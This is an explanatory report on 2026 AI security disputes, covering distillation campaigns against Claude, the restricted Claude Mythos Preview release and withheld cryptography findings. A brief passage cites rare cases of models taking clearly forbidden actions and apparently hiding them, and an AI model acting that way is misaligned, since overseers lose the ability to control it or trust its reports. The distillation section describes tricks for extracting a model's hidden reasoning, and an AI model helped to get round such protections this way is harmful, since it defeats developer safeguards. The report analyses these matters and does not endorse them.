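### The cost to research

The first two levels impose little burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies may already have reached them. They expect ISL3 to restrict daily work noticeably, and ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation operates. They don't estimate how much slower research would become.

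The delay arises because someone has to write Dr Chen's summary and guess which details she needs. If the recipe fails with certain data for a reason that only she would recognise, neither team may notice. Oppenheimer made much the same argument against compartments at Los Alamos. AI research may suffer even more at ISL5, because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

RAND's experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strict security was expensive. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth that expense. The panel was better placed to judge threats than costs, since only one of its 20 members was listed as an expert in AI research.

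A company could limit the burden by reserving compartments for a few ideas that would stay valuable for years. If rivals are likely to discover a method within months, guarding it at ISL4 could lose the company more time than secrecy saves. But researchers don't always know which ideas will matter.

### Vetting by nationality

At ISL5, only people cleared by a single government could work with the most sensitive insights, and foreign nationals would have no routine access. AI companies recruit worldwide, so applying this rule widely would exclude much of their workforce.

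Nationality is also a crude guide to loyalty. A rule that admitted permanent residents would have let Ding in, because he became one the year before he started copying. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him but not Klaus Fuchs, who was a British citizen by the time he reached Los Alamos. Chhabria's ruling suggests that Ding acted for money, as people of any nationality might. Checks on outside jobs and unexplained travel would have been more relevant in his case than checks on birthplace.

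Excluding people can also strengthen a rival. While Ding was looking for investors, an employee compared him to Qian Xuesen, a US-educated rocket engineer who left for China during the anti-communist scare of the 1950s. Qian later helped develop China's first satellite and its first intercontinental missile. More recently, the first Trump administration's China Initiative prosecuted a series of academics of Chinese origin, mostly without success, and the Biden administration ended the program in 2022.

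A company can still vet individuals without treating their nationality as evidence against them, though this is slower and more intrusive.

### Staff who cannot see the work

Compartments also reduce the number of employees who could notice that a project is dangerous or that managers have misled a regulator. RAND's protected reporting channel at ISL2 helps only people who know enough to report something. At ISL5, an engineer who sees one part of a system may not know what the whole system is for.

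Some of the tools for catching spies would also catch whistleblowers. At ISL4, a company distributes slightly different versions of a document so it can trace a leaked copy to a person or group. It may also examine the content of employees' messages and review what they publish. An employee who wanted to show a journalist or regulator evidence of wrongdoing would have good reason to fear being identified.

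One solution is to give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment. But RAND's ISL5 forbids staff in the top compartments from working across them, because a person who knows everything is the best possible target for a foreign intelligence service. An exception for reviewers would bring back some of that risk, but the risk seems worth accepting if the group is small and well vetted and its members can report to a regulator without the company's permission. The law would also have to protect employees who give a regulator confidential documents, since a company could otherwise treat that as theft.

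## Distillation campaigns against American models

A company can also acquire some of a rival model's abilities without taking any weights or documents, by sending the model many questions as a customer and training its own model on the answers. In 2026 American developers, and then the US government, accused several Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, ChatGPT and other models on a vast scale.

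### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named the technique "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). To make large models cheaper to run, they trained a small "student" network to behave like a large "teacher".

A network that recognises handwritten digits gives each possible digit a probability. Suppose the teacher looks at a 2 and gives 90% to "2", 7% to "3" and 3% to "7". The correct label tells the student only that this is a 2. The teacher's probabilities also tell it that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. During training, the student adjusts its weights to reduce a number called the loss:

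L = −α T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − (1 − α) log q_c

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for digit i, qᵢ is the student's, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct digit. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher versus the correct label. The "temperature" T flattens both sets of probabilities in the first term, so differences among the unlikely digits count for more. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance.

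With T set to 1, the sum in the first term is 0.39 for a student that matches the teacher exactly and 0.42 for one that swaps the probabilities for "3" and "7". The second term is the same for both students, because both give 90% to the right digit.

A language model works in a similar way, but chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. A developer distilling its own model can use all those probabilities. A customer normally gets only the text, in which each token is a single draw from the teacher's probabilities. The student then learns to make the teacher's actual answer more likely:

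L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the question and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. Averaged over enough answers, this loss pushes the student towards the same probabilities as the original method does at a temperature of 1. But it needs far more data, because a token with a 1% chance turns up only about once in a hundred answers.

### What passes to the student

Hinton and his colleagues tested their method on 10,000 images of digits. The large teacher network made 67 mistakes. A smaller student network made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone, but only 74 when also trained on the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained information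 about roughly what a 3 looks like.

Training on sampled answers can be much less effective. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained fairly small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models improved little or not at all at tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's confident style, and starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding more of ChatGPT's answers.

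Written reasoning seems to transfer better. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15. DeepSeek reported a similar effect when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, using 800,000 examples. A student model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the same competition, against 47% for a model of that size that had learned by trial and error. R1 itself scored 79.8%. These students were already capable models before distillation, so the experiments don't show that a company could get a good model from distillation alone.

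The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training know-how, and it may not get the teacher's safeguards either. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude for biological weapons or hacking. This is plausible, since a company collecting good code has no reason to collect refusals. The same safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from passing to the student. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, a more advanced model, then found its defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

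### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

MiniMax carried out over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million, and both mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek carried out only 150,000 exchanges, but its requests were more varied. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers so that DeepSeek could train a model by rewarding good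 ones. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, made the same accusation in a memorandum. He described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks that exposed proprietary information, as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. TechRadar reported that the State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

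Anthropic's next accusation concerned Alibaba, a much larger company. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic claimed that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint advisory (AA26-251A) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Two days later, Anthropic published a threat report accusing five of these companies, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic now attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, a period that partly overlaps with the one in Anthropic's June letter.

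The September report also described Chinese companies passing their own customers' questions to Claude. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 questions in ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If this is true, Moonshot was sending its customers' questions to an American company and hiding this from both the customers and Anthropic.

### Why the accounts are hard to spot

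Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the buyers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network opened another.

The June figures show why this works:

28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account.

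That averages about 26 a day over 45 days, which a programmer could easily reach in a morning. The same calculation with Infobae's counts for the episodes in the September report gives very different results.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba-linked, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba-linked, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
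| Moonshot, forwarded questions | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Z.ai, reasoning extraction | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 280 |

At its peak, the Alibaba-linked campaign averaged one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night. No person could keep up that rate, but a business that has built Claude into its software could far exceed it. A rate limit strict enough to stop the campaign would therefore cut off paying customers too.

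Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. In its example, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of accounts that share payment methods send tens of thousands of variations of it.

### How good the evidence is

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its February findings. It matched network addresses and other technical details, traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and in some cases got confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. These methods are sensible, but a reseller's traffic mixes many customers together, which makes it easier to misidentify who is behind a request.

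Three agencies back the advisory, but it isn't entirely independent, since it repeats Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. It also says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer this as an inference, with no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

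In the advisory, the agencies say that distillation helped train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and that V3's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of the American models on the agencies' list came out, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Those later models may have helped with updates to V3 and R1, but not with the originals. Of the listed models, only the older GPT-4 variants could have contributed to the original V3, which the $5.6 million refers to. DeepSeek has acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied including them deliberately.

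If Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as claimed, it also had little time to do so. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stage of training.

China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to changes in its architecture, which doesn't rule out the claim that it also trained on Claude's answers.

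Some evidence comes from outside the dispute. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* summarizes the investigation in Ukrainian. The Reuters findings make a blanket denial hard to believe, though they can't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

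### Whether it is theft

Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for sale. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model in 2023, and few people treated it as a national security issue.

A distiller also uses answers that the developer has sold. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally give customers the rights to the answers they receive but forbid using them to build a competing model, so a customer who does this breaches the contract. Copyright is little help to the developer, because American law protects only works with a human author. A claim of trade-secret theft, the crime for which a jury convicted Linwei Ding, would also be difficult, because the developer would have to argue that answers it sold to millions of people were secret.

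The claim of theft is stronger where the developer was hiding what was taken. Developers often withhold a model's full reasoning and show customers only a summary. Anthropic says that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and that Moonshot got round the protections by replaying material between sessions. If that account is accurate, "theft" is a fair description of deliberately extracting the reasoning, though a poor one for collecting ordinary answers. Using false accounts to enter a market that the seller has closed is also dishonest, whatever the customer does with the answers.

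American developers are in an awkward position to complain about distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they trained their own models on text by authors who never agreed to it, and that many of those authors are suing. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's accusation alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay authors in a settlement. That case concerned pirated copies of books, and the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. If a company may learn from a novel without the novelist's permission, it is hard to see why learning from a chatbot's answers is worse, apart from the breach of contract and the use of false accounts. Those differences may not persuade novelists whose books Anthropic took from pirate sites.

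Anthropic also has money at stake. It was preparing to go public when it accused Alibaba, and investors had reason to ask whether rivals could cheaply copy its product, as Osmonbekov (2026) discussed in Fortune. The accusation also supports chip export controls, which Anthropic already favoured. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because that progress depends partly on American models. That could be true, but the argument means that good Chinese models no longer count as evidence against the controls. Supporters of the controls should want someone other than Anthropic to check how much the progress depends on Claude.

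### How much the Chinese companies depend on it

The three agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* reports that some outside experts disagree, saying distillation alone can't explain how quickly Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek have improved.

The volumes suggest that its importance depends on the stage of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges provided 1,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be

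151 million × 1,000 = 151 billion tokens.

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as Claude's answers contained. The answers therefore couldn't have replaced pre-training, which gives a model its basic abilities. But 151 million examples is a very large number for post-training, almost 190 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are less than a fifth of the R1 set, and can't have made much difference unless they were unusually well chosen.

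In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the fight against distillation to slow post-training for some Chinese companies in the near term. He expects limits on computing power to have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

If American companies make distillation harder and Chinese releases slow down, the delay is a rough measure of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One anonymous source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the best sign so far that distillation matters to a leading Chinese developer. But it comes from one person,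 who blamed the safeguards only in part, and new American restrictions on computing arrived in the same month. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that week, based on an existing model and a new design.

### Making distillation harder

By the time of its February disclosure, Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the resellers had exploited most. Stricter checks make accounts harder to open, but they also burden honest customers, and a network that already loses accounts every day can keep operating despite many closures.

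In October, Anthropic announced stronger measures, which Zhou (2026) describes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also uses a two-stage detector to look for bulk extraction. It cuts the quotas of suspected distillers, closes their accounts and charges them for some requests even when they get nothing useful back.

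Anthropic says these changes reduced the amount of reasoning that anyone could extract by 90% to 99%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this figure, and it covers only reasoning. A distiller can still train on the final answers, because the service has to give its customers usable ones. Anthropic also puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could still mean wrongly flagging up to 1,000 of every million innocent accounts it checks.

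The government's advisory goes further and recommends that companies secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning. A distiller who was told would change accounts. The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom companies should inform. But a company first has to recognise them, and someone running a large independent test sends thousands of similar questions, just as a distiller does. If the company gets this wrong, the evaluator may publish false results about the model without ever learning why. The countermeasure can also hide worse answers from businesses that pay for full quality and have a right to know if they aren't getting it.

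In March 2026 Anthropic quietly began checking for Chinese time zones and for addresses linked to Chinese AI companies, according to Xataka. A researcher discovered the checks, users complained, and Anthropic withdrew them.

Companies also need to act together, because a distiller can move to whichever model is easiest to reach. According to GSMinfo's summary of Reuters, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models once OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by April. The agencies want cloud companies and resellers to take part too, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't say who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

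### Sanctions and bills

Osmonbekov reported that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation when Anthropic accused Alibaba. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga had proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models, and to consider sanctions against them. These could include adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would require American suppliers to get a licence before selling to them. The bill was still pending in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

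The House China committee also wanted the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial espionage and wanted prosecutors to pursue individual cases. Ding's partial acquittal shows how hard it can be to prove the necessary link to a foreign government. The advisory contains only an inference that Beijing was aware.

Two other proposals would penalise buyers rather than distillers. The Senate's draft defence budget law would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would extend a similar ban to the whole federal government and to software built on such models. Neither had become law by mid-October, according to Zhou, and the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested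 that the American companies' own defences could reduce the need for immediate government action.

Sanctions might not achieve much. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the White House's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. The laboratories already can't buy Claude openly, and putting them on the Entity List wouldn't remove the open-weight models they have published. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, over claims that it was helping to modernise China's military. It has since released some of the best open-weight models in the world and, if Anthropic is right, distilled Claude to improve them.

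## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public

If customers are likely to misuse a model in dangerous ways, its developer can refuse to sell it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and offered it only to organisations it had chosen. A mistake on Anthropic's website had already revealed the model to the public, and outsiders reportedly began using it on the day Anthropic announced it.

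### Files in public view

Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. They first spent 24 hours checking that it wouldn't damage the company's own systems, which Anthropic had never done before.

The public learned of Claude Mythos on 26 March. Anthropic managed its website with a program that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and somebody had apparently forgotten to. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that nearly 3,000 unpublished files were available to anyone who knew how to request them. Most seem to have been old banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic closed public access after Nolan contacted the company,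 blamed human error, and said the files didn't involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking. The company expected a wave of similar models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give defenders early access. It then confirmed that it was testing such a model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Days later, it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

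Any would-be thief could learn from the exposed files that the model existed and what it was good at, but the files did not contain the model itself. The public also learned about the model from them, 12 days before Anthropic chose to announce it. By the April launch, government testers had examined the model and Anthropic had discussed it with American officials, so the company wasn't hiding it from the state. But Anthropic's staff had used the model for a month before people whose software it could break into heard of it.

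### Project Glasswing

Anthropic explained on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), why it was withholding the model. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's own developers don't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

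An attacker could use this ability as easily as a defender. Anthropic expected other developers, not all of them careful, to have similar models before long. It wanted the makers of important software to repair their products before then.

Eleven organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

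In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic looked for ones where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### Who chose the recipients

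Anthropic itself chose to withhold the model, although it consulted the US government before the June expansion. It states in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. Anthropic could therefore also have reversed the decision.

A company can generally choose its customers, but Anthropic's choice of who got early access affected many people who had no part in it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access presumably helped them against smaller competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, so they were Anthropic's business partners as well as defenders. An impartial committee would probably have picked most of the same companies, because so many people depend on their software. It might also have included more hospitals and water companies from the start. Anthropic acknowledged in June that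 its first group had too few organisations from those industries.

Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might eventually run this kind of work. That June, the US government issued an export-control order on two newer Anthropic models.

Anthropic had fuller access to the model than any partner. Its risk report says staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding, producing data and other tasks. Withholding a model from the public doesn't reduce the risks of this internal use. The system card mentions rare cases in which Anthropic's models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide those actions.

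### Use without permission

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private chat channel had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. The group got in through a member who was an Anthropic contractor, according to *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg report. The members reportedly avoided hacking and gave the model harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

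Anthropic said it was investigating and had so far found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or that anyone had compromised its own systems. The claims about the group's harmless intentions and the other models therefore rest on Bloomberg's reporting.

If the report is right, the restriction failed on its first day because of one person with legitimate access. This kind of failure becomes more likely as a programme grows. Suppose that each of 50 organisations lets 20 people use the model, and that each person has a one in a thousand chance of sharing access during a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

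1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 200 organisations and 4,000 people, it rises to 98%. These figures are invented, and good monitoring would lower them, but a developer with thousands of authorised users should expect some to break the rules.

### Access and possession

The group reportedly had access to a running model, and nothing in the report suggests that it had the weights. Every request to a hosted model goes through computers that the developer or its suppliers control, so Anthropic could close the account and, if it kept records, check what the group had asked for. If the members had copied the weights to their own machines, Anthropic could have done neither.

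The exposed drafts had already shown how hard it is to withdraw a copy. Anthropic closed its file store on 26 March, but copies of the draft announcement had allegedly appeared online by the next day, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

Access can still do lasting damage, because users keep the model's output. Someone who spent two weeks using the model to look for zero-day flaws would still have a list of them after Anthropic closed the account. Each flaw loses most of its value once developers fix it and users install the fix, but someone with the weights can keep looking for new ones.

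### Restricted release before Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In 2022, Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, set out a more lasting arrangement, which he called "structured access". The developer lets people use a model through a channel that limits what they can do with it and stops them from copying or changing it. OpenAI only delayed releasing GPT-2's weights, but under structured access users never get the weights. Most closed-weight models now work this way. The public can usually still use them, but Anthropic also restricted who could use Mythos Preview.

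The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that no developer had initially withheld a model from all public use since OpenAI did so with GPT-2. He says GPT-2 turned out to be harmless but thinks the caution was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know what the model could do. GPT-2 shows that developers can misjudge danger, but Anthropic had stronger evidence in 2026 because it could cite real software flaws that maintainers had already patched.

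In October Anthropic made restricted access a more permanent part of its business, with three tiers for security professionals who pass its checks. It planned to move the Glasswing members into one of these tiers.

### Whether the head start helped

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. One Palo Alto Networks release included more than five times the usual number of fixes. These companies have engineers who can repair their code, and the head start seems to have helped them a good deal.

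Results were slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 such projects.

| Progress by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws in open-source software |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without checking | 530 |
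| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. From its checks so far, Anthropic expected about 3,900 of the flaws to be real and serious. If maintainers had made all 75 patches after the launch, six and a half weeks earlier, they were fixing about 12 a week. At that rate the work would take

3,900 ÷ 12 = 325 weeks, or more than six years.

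The true patching rate was probably already higher, because Anthropic missed some patches that maintainers didn't announce. It also expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But the rate would have to rise enormously, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Some attackers may not have had to wait that long. The UK's AI Security Institute found a large jump in hacking ability in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same April, so withholding Mythos Preview could not reserve that ability for defenders. Glasswing was also small for the problem Anthropic described. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations to the programme.

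### The charge of marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also found it odd that so few flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic asked people to trust it instead of releasing details.

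The evidence that Mythos was exceptional is good but not conclusive. In the AI Security Institute's tests, it was the first model to complete both simulated attacks. But that result measures how well a model carries out an attack, and Schneier was talking about finding flaws. Mozilla's tenfold increase is more relevant, but it compares Mythos only with another Anthropic model, on a different version of Firefox.

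VulnCheck, a security company, questioned whether the flaws were as numerous and severe as Anthropic implied, since Claude had rated their severity. It described one set of findings that included three false alarms, one harmless bug and one real vulnerability. The human checks in Anthropic's update were more favourable. About 91% of the 1,752 findings checked were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. Claude's ratings were therefore often too high, though even the lower figure would still mean thousands of dangerous flaws.

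Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, because attackers would have used them. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases a report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report existed in the same words when the hash was published. The hash can't show whether the flaw is serious, but it stops Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards.

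The announcement was good publicity for Anthropic, which was selling part of the remedy for the danger it described. That commercial interest is a reason to want outside tests of its claims, and withholding a model makes such tests harder. Anthropic did let government bodies and other outsiders test Mythos Preview, but it chose the testers itself.

### Keeping discoveries secret

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that they were also withholding discoveries about encryption made while testing unreleased models. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who found a shortcut might be able to read private messages or forge digital signatures. Governments have been preparing to replace some older methods with "post-quantum" ones, which rely on different problems that even quantum computers shouldn't be able to solve.

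On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two American post-quantum standards. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, outside experts said it fell far short of breaking either one. Two days later the National Security Agency issued its warning about AI companies' undisclosed discoveries and called for a much faster move to post-quantum encryption, but joined other agencies in playing down the immediate danger. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported for Axios, in *The world is not ending*, that even specialists struggled to tell how serious the problem was and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

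In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet", and that these did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods, and said they would not publish how they had found the weaknesses or exactly when. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

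The findings seem to be real. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. But independent cryptographers couldn't examine it as they had examined Anthropic's published attack, so the public had to rely on official assurances about the danger.

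Newspapers also reported that, before issuing its warning, the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small, separate team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA had confirmed or denied this by 4 December (Cornelißen, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, 2026). AFP took the companies' statement the next day as a sign that their tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). In the statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

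Her argument also suggests that the secret may not last. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and a third group could do the same without stealing anything. The public warning may even help such a group, because other researchers can learn from it that there is something to find and that they can ignore the post-quantum standards. The US government had a similar problem in 1979, when its lawsuit over the hydrogen bomb article signalled that the author was broadly right.

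Withholding the details still makes more sense here than for an ordinary software flaw. A company can fix a browser and send users the update, but thousands of organisations have to change their systems to replace a weak encryption method. Those changes also don't protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded in the hope of reading them later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later", as Protothema explains. The details could remain dangerous for as long as the contents of those messages matter.

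The companies' decision to confide in the NSA is more troubling. The NSA protects American communications, but it also breaks other people's codes, so it benefits from learning about weaknesses before anyone else. Newspapers reported that it had spent months using AI to review encryption standards and was keeping the results secret. The NSA has called for a faster transition, which would close these weaknesses, and that makes it less likely that it wanted to preserve them for its own use. But it could still have delayed its warning, and the companies won't say exactly when they made their discoveries. They could publish hashes of their findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws, so that outsiders could eventually check what the companies knew when they published the hashes.

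## The US export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos Preview, but the US government restricted access to its next two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from every foreign national, and within hours the company switched them off for all its customers.

### From voluntary vetting to a ban

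On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. It told federal agencies to set up a framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. Participation was voluntary, and the White House said it was not imposing mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out.

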